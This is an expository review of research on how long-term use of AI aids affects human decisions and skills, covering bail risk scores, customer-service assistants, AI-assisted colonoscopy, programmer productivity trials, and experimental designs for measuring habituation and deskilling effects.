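A radiologist who relies appropriately on an AI program can still lose the skill of reading scans without it. De Jong notes that research on repeated use has focused on whether people rely appropriately on AI, and has paid less attention to whether they can still reason without it.

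Some designers try to reduce over-reliance by adding prompts that make people stop and think before they accept advice, but these prompts could contribute to the problem. De Jong warns that people may learn to click through them, as they do with familiar warnings, or may come to reflect only when prompted. If the program went down, someone who depended on the prompts would lose both the advice and the habit of questioning her own answers.

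In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) used records from Lichess, a free chess website, to measure performance without the aid. Players can ask a chess program much stronger than any human to assess every move and show better ones, but only after the game, so the quality of their moves in later games reflects their own skill. The data cover 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against bots, up to each person's fiftieth game. Players who reached fifty games took 53 days on average.

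Riedl and Bogert found that players were more likely to request AI feedback on a win (21%) than on a loss (11%). In a simple analysis, players' later play improved slightly as they accumulated feedback on losses and got slightly worse as they accumulated feedback on wins. But motivated players seek more feedback and would have improved anyway. When Riedl and Bogert corrected for this self-selection, both effects disappeared, and AI feedback had no effect on later play on average.

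The correction is open to question because it relies partly on whether a player had ever used the feature before, and a player may first try it just when she becomes more serious about chess. The result also concerns feedback that arrives after people have done their own thinking. A program that shows the radiologist a category before she has examined the scan could affect her skill quite differently, and the chess data can't show how. Still, a researcher can easily go wrong with records of voluntary use. Without the correction, she would have credited the analysis of lost games with improvement that probably came from the players' own effort.

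## What records of long use in real work show

The chess players chose when to ask for AI feedback, and people at work often choose when to use an aid too. Researchers who study long use therefore look for changes in the aid that its users did not choose, such as a new law, a gradual rollout or a software failure. The best-known examples come from courts, customer service, endoscopy and programming.

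### Judges who returned to old habits

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before the trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Kentucky has used some kind of algorithm for this since the 1970s and made its use mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The state wanted fewer people in jail.

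In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found that judges at first became more likely to release defendants, especially those whom the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of this change had disappeared, the news site The Intercept (2020) reports. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site. Nobody oversaw how judges used the tool's scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

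The law applied to the whole state, so there was no unaffected Kentucky court to use as a comparison. Changes in crime, policing or the judges themselves could have contributed to the decline over more than four years. It is also unclear whether the scores caused the early change, because a recommendation can influence a judge without telling her anything new. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases a man on the algorithm's recommendation can share the blame if he commits a crime. If Kentucky's judges changed their decisions for this reason, the effect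 could well have faded once they saw that nobody was checking.

Returning to old habits is harmful only if the judges' own decisions were worse than the algorithm's. This is hard to establish because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a method to deal with this problem and applied it to bail decisions in one US city from October 2016 onwards. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it did, and most of these judges made overrides that were no more accurate than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so a ban on overrides would have prevented some good decisions along with many bad ones.

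A judge may override a tool for reasons that a measure of misconduct leaves out, such as a defendant's job or children. The result also comes from a different place and a different tool, so it does not prove that Kentucky's judges made worse decisions as they gradually returned to their earlier practice, though it makes worse decisions more likely than better ones.

Judges' reliance on an aid can also change for reasons unrelated to the aid. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three researchers found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the extra reliance brought little benefit that the researchers could detect.

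### What customer service agents kept when the software failed

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large company that sells business software. An assistant built on the language model GPT-3 followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who did not.

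On average, the assistant increased the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15%. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30%. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months of experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

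Agents followed the suggestions more closely over time, including the most skilled agents, even though the suggestions made their conversations slightly worse. One possible reason is that an agent sees immediately how much typing a suggestion saves but never sees how the customer would have reacted to her own reply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that if the best agents write fewer replies of their own, future versions of the assistant may be less able to solve new problems, because the assistant learns from what good agents write.

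When the assistant failed unexpectedly, support agents remained more productive than they had been before they ever used it. The gains were largest among agents who had used it for longer and followed it more closely. Bainbridge's argument that plant operators lose skill when a machine does the work would suggest the opposite. But a plant operator mostly watches gauges, whereas a support agent reads a worked answer to a real problem many times a day and decides whether to send it.

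Outages are useful to researchers because agents do not choose when they happen and cannot prepare for them. The main rival explanation for agents' improvement is practice, since they get better over several months with or without an assistant. Agents who had not yet received the assistant help to show how much improvement to expect from practice alone. The link between improvement and following suggestions closely also suggests that agents learned something from the assistant, though those who follow suggestions closely may simply be keener to learn.

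The outage result is also an average, so a gain across the whole group could hide a decline among the best agents, who had the least to learn from the suggestions and the most skill to lose. Fewer new agents quit once they had the assistant, so those who stayed in the job with it may have differed from those who stayed without it.

### Finding polyps after months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for polyps, including *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI programs can now mark suspected polyps on the video as the doctor withdraws the camera.

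Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI program. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures for 19 experienced doctors. These doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period.

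The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational and compared two periods, with nothing to show what would have happened without AI. The patients who had unassisted examinations may have differed between the periods, or the season may have affected the results. A busier schedule could also have caused the fall, because doctors see less when they hurry. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment for other factors, but the adjustment could only account for differences the researchers had recorded.

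Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the question differently in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Their study ran at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

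| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

A change in who did the examinations accounts for nearly all of the apparent improvement in the inexperienced doctors' 36.3%, which would otherwise suggest that they had kept more than half of their gain. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates. If every doctor had returned to exactly their rate before AI, the group's figure would still have been 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for differences between doctors, therefore finds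 almost no lasting effect.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations while they were still using AI for other patients, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be less reassuring for a hospital where the program occasionally goes down than for a doctor who gives up AI for good.

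The results may also conflict less than they seem to. Both teams expressed the change as an *odds ratio*, where 1 means no change and lower values mean fewer detections. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. For experienced doctors in Norway it was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A true value of 0.8 fits both intervals. It would lower a detection rate of 28% to about 24%, which is a serious loss, and the Norwegian study was too small to rule it out. (The comparison is rough, because the two studies counted different things.)

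Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors relied too little on AI to lose skill because of it. They found no more polyps with it than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Of the six experienced doctors, three had lower rates after AI than before it and three had higher ones.

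Training with AI could have a different effect from adopting it later. In a retrospective study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that those who had trained with AI went on to do better on quality measures. With only six doctors, one or two talented trainees could produce such a difference.

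### Programmers who thought they were faster

The research organisation METR ran a randomized trial of AI in programmers' own work, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from large, mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

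Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. Before starting, the developers expected on average that AI would cut this to 76 minutes. After the study, they believed AI had cut it to 80. In fact, tasks with AI took 19% longer, or 119 minutes (95% confidence interval 102 to 139).

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about how AI would change those times, perhaps because a developer never does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. Self-flattery does not fully explain the error, because economists and machine-learning experts who had read a description of the study also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

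Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but spent some of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. Their expertise probably limited how much the AI could help, because a newcomer to the same project would have had more to gain.

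The developers mostly used Anthropic models released by early 2025, in an editor called Cursor. Far more capable coding agents have since replaced them, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The gap between the time people believed they saved and the time recorded is still relevant, because it shows that a programmer can use a tool for dozens of hours and still be wrong about whether it saves time. Any survey that asks people how much AI helps them is open to the same error, whatever the true effect is now.

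METR (2026) tried to update the result with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger.

The coin toss no longer worked as intended, because many developers did not want to risk having to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Others submitted a task and then failed to complete it when the coin toss ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the coin toss.

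Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI would save her 80 minutes on each of three tasks and nothing on the rest, which is 24% of her total time. If she leaves those three out of the study, even a perfectly randomized experiment on the other seven will show no time savings.

Developers who refuse to work without AI may do so because it saves them hours, because it makes the work more pleasant or because they are out of practice without it. One said that programming the old way felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The developers of 2025 also believed that AI was saving them time, so enthusiasm alone does not show that it does.

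### More code and less human checking

Companies keep detailed records of programming, so researchers can follow many more people for longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked developers to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

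Developers did reach the target, with the average rising from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46%. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time, so it could have come from better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI.

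The company had made the number of pull requests a target, but developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests.

He and colleagues also conclude that the gain grows as developers use AI more. Output first jumped by about 12%, and in their model the rest of the gain comes from accumulated use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest gained nothing. The role of accumulated use is less certain than the initial jump, because productive developers accumulate more AI-written code, so high output may be a cause of heavy use as well as a result of it. When the researchers instead sorted the gain by time since adoption, output was 1.32 times its earlier level after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine,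 a small and uneven rise.

The code review records bear more directly on reliance. By the end of the study, AI had contributed to about 90% of pull requests, so reviewers were usually deciding whether to accept a machine's work. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
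| Review by a person with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers did not comment less, so the smaller share in the second row is not clear evidence of growing complacency. Because the total grew so much, about 1.7 times as many pull requests received a human comment as before, which is slightly more per reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

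Whether this was a mistake depends on how many errors got through. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and the AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. Both tests are weak, because fewer people were looking for errors and a fault in a program's design may cause no trouble for years. He and colleagues therefore rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

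In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They compared the two for up to 30 weeks after adoption.

The combined effect of the successive generations of AI tools shrinks at each step from writing code to publishing a program:

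| Measure of output | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (published versions of a program) | 30% |

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work that remains at each step, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. In their model, more code helps the next step only as far as people can keep up. If code multiplies by *A* and human effort stays the same, output at the next step multiplies by

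(*θ* × *A*^−3 + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3),

where *θ* is how strongly that step depends on the supply of code. The exponents follow from their estimate of how poorly code substitutes for human effort. With *θ* at 0.5, twice as much code raises the next step's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

People may adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools that do not use AI and found very small effects. But they saw only public projects and could not measure code quality directly, so the shrinking effect could also mean that much of the additional code was not worth releasing.

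The result again depended heavily on when it was measured. In the first week after developers adopted autonomous agents, the agents' commits amounted to 554% of the developers' usual weekly number. After 21 to 30 weeks, they amounted to 34%. The first week evidently included a burst of experimentation, so measuring only that week would have overestimated the lasting effect about sixteenfold.

### What a longer record adds, and what it leaves out

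Kentucky's judges relied on risk scores less as the years passed, while support agents came to rely on suggestions more, including agents whose work the suggestions made slightly worse. A short experiment could have shown that judges respond to the scores or that new agents work faster with suggestions, but not how their reliance would change over time.

The difference may come from what the aid did for its users. An agent who accepts a suggestion saves typing every time, but a judge who follows a risk score saves little effort and risks public blame if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, people gradually come to do whatever is easier or safer for them, and the aid's accuracy has only a limited influence on whether they follow it, though two settings are too few to establish this.

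All four settings provide part of the evidence needed to judge sustained performance, which includes decisions made without the aid.

| Setting | Main measure of results | What it can miss | Evidence of work without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Defendants' misconduct before trial | What detained defendants would have done | Decisions from before the scores |
| Customer service | Issues resolved per hour | Small losses in the quality of conversations | Unexpected outages |
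| Endoscopy | Examinations that found an adenoma or larger polyp | Growths that nobody saw | Unassisted examinations during or after a period of use |
| Programming | Task times, pull requests, releases and reversed changes | Faults that nobody has found yet | Tasks for which a coin toss ruled out AI |

The gaps in the third column matter most for measuring over-reliance. If a program fails to flag a polyp and the doctor moves on because of that, the records show only an examination that found nothing. The studies therefore cannot show how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice over the months.

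The fourth column also has gaps. The Polish centres had no comparison group of doctors who were never given AI, so their figures cannot isolate the *skilling effect*, the difference in unassisted performance between people who have used an aid and people who never have. In programming, the people who relied most on AI were the least willing to be tested without it.

Even the outages in customer service tested only a failure that is easy to notice. When suggestions stop appearing, every agent notices at once and starts writing her own replies. If an update made the suggestions worse but they kept appearing, agents would have no such clear signal. The outages do not show how long agents with a year of good experience would take to notice that kind of failure.

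## Experimental designs for effects that build up over time

Records of real work rarely show what people would have decided without the aid. An experimenter can find out by randomizing who gets the aid and when. The simplest method is to randomize case by case, so that a radiologist, for example, sees the program's advice on some scans but not others. Wang and Baiocchi found this design in 52 of the 274 trials they reviewed. The design compares each person's decisions with and without the aid, so differences in skill between people hardly matter.

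The comparison is fair only if advice on one scan doesn't change how the radiologist reads the next. Researchers call such a change *interference*. From the advice on Monday's scans, she may learn a new sign of cancer, come to expect help or get annoyed by false alarms. Any of these effects will carry over to Tuesday's scans, whether or not they come with advice.

### One judge and every other case

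*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of bail risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there either releases an arrestee on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment calculates the scores from age and criminal history and recommends one of the two decisions.

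A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. Only one judge took part. The published analysis covers the first arrest of each of 1,891 people.

The printout had little effect on how often the judge granted signature bonds, which was in 705 of the 948 cases with a printout and 705 of the 943 without one. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge did respond to it somewhat. Decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases with a printout and 69.9% without, but they were no more accurate with the printout.

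This shows what happened when the judge saw scores for half of the cases. We can conclude that scores for every case would also have little effect only if we assume there was no interference between cases. Imai and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable because they analysed only first arrests, which prevents a person's first case from affecting that person's second. But the same judge decided all the cases and could apply lessons from one person's scores to the next person's case. The judge also knew which cases had scores. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reply to the discussants* that they could not have hidden this from the judge.

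Imai and colleagues also tested for interference by checking whether the judge decided differently when more of the cases on the previous hearing date had come with scores. They found no sign of this (*p* = 0.71), but they advise caution because the test could reliably detect only a large effect. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect if going from no scores to scores for all of the previous hearing date's cases multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by 2.7.

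Raji and Liu (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. If the judge responds to the overall share of her cases in which she has seen scores, her behaviour will settle down after the early cases, because that share stays close to one half. Researchers would then learn almost nothing from comparing one day with the next, however many cases they had.

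The design is still in use. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a newer trial of the same tool, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The trial randomized by defendant, so someone arrested twice stayed in the same group. This deals with interference between cases involving the same defendant, but the same judges still decided some cases with scores and others without.

### Three ways a judge's response can change

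Raji and Liu model how likely a judge is to follow a recommendation that differs from her own decision. In their *exposure* model, this probability rises as she sees scores for a larger share of cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone alike may ignore scores she sees only occasionally. In the *limited capacity* model, the probability falls as she sees more high-risk predictions, because she can act on only so many. In the *lost trust* model, it falls as she sees more errors.

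Suppose a judge acting alone would impose cash bail in 30 of 100 cases. The tool recommends cash bail in those 30 cases and in 20 others, and is wrong in 25 of the 100. The judge starts with a 50% chance of following the tool in the 20 cases where they differ. Her experience then changes this chance by 0.4 times a share of her past cases. Depending on the model, this is the share in which she saw any score, a high-risk recommendation or an error.

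| Model | Chance of following: scores on half the cases | Chance of following: scores on all cases | Extra bail decisions per 100: trial's estimate | Extra bail decisions per 100: full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 70% | 90% | 14 | 18 |
| Limited capacity | 40% | 30% | 8 | 6 |
| Lost trust | 45% | 40% | 9 | 8 |

Randomizing case by case underestimates the tool's effect in the first model and overestimates it in the other two. The lost trust model also requires the judge to find out when the tool was wrong, and she often can't do so for people she has detained.

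Raji and Liu used the Wisconsin data to simulate trials with several imaginary judges. Changing how often each judge saw scores changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The error could be this large if judges behave as the models assume, but the simulations don't establish that the real judge did, and the real data include only 154 non-white women.

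The judge may also learn how the tool scores people and apply this to cases without a printout. Raji and Liu mention this possibility but mostly leave it out of their models. Such learning would make her decisions with and without scores more alike, so a trial could find little effect even if the tool had changed how she decided every case. The two totals of 705 signature bonds fit both this explanation and the simpler one that the scores made little difference.

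Raji and Liu recommend randomizing at two levels. Researchers would first randomly assign each judge a share of cases to see with scores, such as none, half or all, and then randomly choose which of the judge's cases have them. They could then see whether the effect of the scores depends on the share. This design requires many judges, since two judges might differ simply because one is stricter. Raji and Liu's illustration leaves out this problem by using two judges who are identical apart from their cases.

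### Four effects in week ten

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial of repeated use should measure. Each one compares people at the same time, *t*, who have different histories with the aid. Let *Y*(past, now) be the average quality of their decisions at *t*. "Past" is 1 if they had the aid on every earlier case and 0 if they had it on none. "Now" is 1 if they have the aid on the current case and 0 if they do not.

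Suppose that in week ten of a trial, radiologists who have never had the program read 70% of scans correctly. Those who first get it that week read 82% correctly, those who have had it all along read 76%, and those who have just lost it after nine weeks read 65%.

| Effect | Who is compared | In symbols | Week ten, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, *τ* | Always had the aid, compared with never | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) | 76 − 70 = +6 |
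| Immediate, *δ* | Has it for the first time, compared with never | *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0) | 82 − 70 = +12 |
| Habituation, *Δ* | Always had it, compared with having it for the first time | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1) | 76 − 82 = −6 |
| Skilling, *λ* | Has just lost it, compared with never | *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0) | 65 − 70 = −5 |

A one-shot trial that gave the program to new users in week ten would measure only the +12, which is twice the gain for radiologists who have used it all along. It would miss those radiologists' loss of skill.

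The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 12 − 6 = 6. The skilling effect matters when the aid is unavailable and when a hospital estimates how much the program improves accuracy. If the hospital switched it off for a day, its regular users' accuracy would fall by 11 points, from 76% to 65%. Only 6 of those points are a gain over never having had the program. The other 5 are skill that the radiologists have lost.

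The signs of the effects can suggest what to change. If an aid harms decisions at first but helps later, people may need to practise with it before they use it on real patients. If it helps at first but the benefit shrinks, as in the example, Wang and Baiocchi suggest further training or showing advice only on cases where it is likely to help. But researchers can't tell from a habituation effect of −6 whether people have started to follow the program too readily or to ignore it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the users. Researchers could also compare how often new and regular users follow right and wrong advice.

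Measuring the aid's effect in week one and again in week ten does not isolate habituation, because other things change too. Wang and Baiocchi split the difference into two parts:

*τ*(*t*) − *τ*(1) = (*δ*(*t*) − *δ*(1)) + *Δ*(*t*).

Suppose the program raised regular users' accuracy by 8 points in week one and by 6 in week ten, while new users in week ten gained 12 points, 4 more than new users did in week one. Habituation therefore reduced regular users' gain by 6 points. Their gain fell by only 2 points between the two weeks because something else raised it by 4, perhaps that the later scans were of a kind the program handles well.

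Online companies face the same problem when they test new features. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a Microsoft paper, describes a way to estimate how users adapt to a feature that doesn't require groups to start at different times. This is more practical than staggering the starts, but analysts can more easily mistake a seasonal change for a change in users.

### When people agree with the aid more and more

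Wang and Baiocchi use a simple model to show how far case-by-case randomization can be wrong. It covers yes-or-no decisions and assumes that a person with the aid becomes more likely to agree with it as she uses it more:

chance of agreeing = *q* + *i* + *g* × past exposure.

Here *q* is how often her decisions would match the aid's advice if she did not see it, *i* is the immediate increase when she sees it, and *g* is the further increase that comes with use. Past exposure is a running average between 0 and 1 of how often she had the aid, with more weight on recent cases. It stays near 0.5 if she has the aid on a random half of cases, and rises to 1 if the hospital gives it to her on every case.

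Suppose *q* is 70%, and *i* and *g* are both 10 percentage points. The aid is right 80% of the time. Because there are only two possible answers, she is right when she agrees with right advice or disagrees with wrong advice:

share right = agreement × 0.8 + (1 − agreement) × 0.2.

| | Past exposure | Agreement with the aid | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | | 70% | 62% |
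| With the aid, in a trial that gives it on half the cases | 0.5 | 85% | 71% |
| With the aid, after the hospital gives it on every case | 1 | 90% | 74% |

The trial finds that the aid adds 9 points, when the true effect of full use is 12.

Collecting more cases per person reduces errors due to chance but makes this error worse, because past exposure has more time to build up. Suppose each new case makes up a tenth of the running average, which starts at zero. In a trial with 28 cases per person, the estimate would be +8.0, while people with the aid on every case would have gained 10.0 points on average over the same period. With 280 cases, the estimate would be +8.9 and the average gain 11.8, so the gap would grow from 2.0 to 2.9 points.

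Wang and Baiocchi describe this pattern as developing automation bias, but the person's decisions improve. She also agrees with wrong advice more often, in 90% of cases instead of 70%. But because the aid is usually right, for every ten decisions she changes to match it, about eight become right and two become wrong. If the aid were right only 40% of the time, growing agreement would make her decisions worse, and the trial would show a loss of 3 points when the true loss was 4.

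The model also assumes that she agrees with the program's advice equally often whether it is right or wrong, even when she can't see the advice. Real radiologists would probably agree with right advice more often, since they look at the same image the program analyzes. The example therefore shows the direction of the error better than its size.

A different pattern of behaviour could produce the same trial result. In another of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people develop alert fatigue and agree less as they receive more wrong advice. Suppose the aid raises a person's agreement by 20 points at first, and this gain then shrinks by 5 points for every 10% of her recent cases that came with wrong advice. She receives wrong advice on 10% of cases in the trial and 20% in full use, so her agreement is 85% in the trial and 80% afterwards. The trial again finds +9, but the true effect is +6 instead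 of +12. A hospital that saw only the overall trial result could not tell which of these effects to expect.

In the third model, people gradually learn to follow right advice more and wrong advice less. The trial then underestimates the benefit, because people who have the aid on only half their cases get less practice at telling good advice from bad.

### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can measure all four effects, the *stepped double wedge*. It assigns each person at random to one of four schedules:

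- has the aid throughout the trial
- never has it
- starts without it and gets it in a randomly chosen week
- starts with it and loses it in a randomly chosen week

People in the last two groups switch only once. Clinical researchers use a similar design, the stepped wedge trial, in which clinics start a treatment at different times. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019) adapts the idea to measure habituation. Wang and Baiocchi add the people who stop and the two groups who never switch, so they can also estimate the global and skilling effects.

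In week ten, researchers would compare these groups:

| Effect | First group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Everyone who has had the aid since the start | Everyone who has not had it yet |
| Immediate | People who start in week ten | Everyone who has not had it yet |
| Habituation | Everyone who has had the aid since the start | People who start in week ten |
| Skilling | People who stop in week ten | Everyone who has not had it yet |

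People who will switch later serve as a comparison group until they do. For example, someone who starts in week twelve still counts in week ten as never having had the aid. Each comparison is between people working in the same week, so a change in the season or the mix of patients affects both groups. The last row provides the comparison group that the study of Polish colonoscopy doctors lacked.

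Wang and Baiocchi also derive how many people to put in each group. Their allocation minimizes the total expected error across all four effects in the worst case their assumptions allow. For 100 people and five weeks, their formula assigns about 15 people to never have the aid and 12 to have it throughout. About 42 get the aid later, with 10 to 12 starting in each of weeks two to five, and about 30 lose it, with 7 to 9 stopping in each of those weeks.

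A hospital that only wants to know the four effects in week ten could use a simpler version with four groups of radiologists. One group always has the aid, one never has it, one starts using it in week ten and one stops in week ten. With 100 radiologists, each group could have 25. The full design estimates the effects every week, which is useful when nobody knows in advance how quickly they develop.

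### What the extra information costs

Of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, 189 randomized people. In 124 of these, each person either had the aid throughout or never had it. This simpler design measures the global effect without the error caused by giving each person the aid on only some cases, and it uses data from everyone in every week. But after the first decision, it can't separate the aid's immediate effect from habituation. It also never tests regular users without the aid. The other 65 were crossover trials, where each person works both with and without the aid, in random order. If the aid changes people's skill, those who have it first will carry that change into the period without it.

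The double wedge leaves fewer people for estimating the global effect as the weeks pass. In the five-week example, the estimate uses about 83 of the 100 people in week two but only 27 in week five, because everyone else has switched by then. The margin of error in week five is therefore almost twice what it would be if the hospital had split the 100 people into two equal groups.

The skilling effect is even harder to measure precisely. In week five, researchers would compare about 9 people who have just lost the aid with 15 who never had it. Suppose each person reads 50 scans that week, and their underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 7 points either way, too large to detect a 5-point loss. Combining several weeks would help if the effect were similar in all of them.

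Case-by-case randomization is biased, but it can still estimate the average global effect more accurately than the double wedge because differences between people affect it less. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs and measured their typical error, which combines bias and chance variation. In the growing-agreement model, the double wedge had a smaller error only with more than about 3,678 people when *g* was 5 percentage points, 833 when it was 10 and 175 when it was 20. In the alert fatigue model, it had a smaller error only when the effect of past errors was strongest, and then only with more than about 5,827 people.

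The median trial size in their review was 89 people. At that size, the double wedge is hard to justify if the researchers only want the average global effect. The better reason to use it is that the case-by-case design can't measure the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without assumptions about how people change.

Experience at online companies suggests that short trials often get the direction of an effect right. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. For example, in 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a feature would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

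The size of an effect changes over time more often than its direction. One feature at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but later by only 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and one year. Effects sometimes reverse, especially when a company changes the quality of what users see. Facebook stopped filtering out clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after one month but less active after two years.

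These experiments mostly measure how much people use a service, which can change very differently from how well they make decisions. A hospital also needs to know the size of an effect as well as its direction. In the week-ten example, the immediate and global effects are both positive, so a short trial would show the right direction but overestimate the benefit by a factor of two. The companies' results also provide little evidence about loss of skill, because testing whether users like a feature doesn't measure how well they do a task without it.

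### What the design assumes

The stepped double wedge requires the aid to stay the same throughout the trial. If the vendor updates the program in week six, people who have used it from the start will have formed habits with the old version, while people who start in week ten will have used only the new one. The difference between the two groups would then reflect both habituation and the update.

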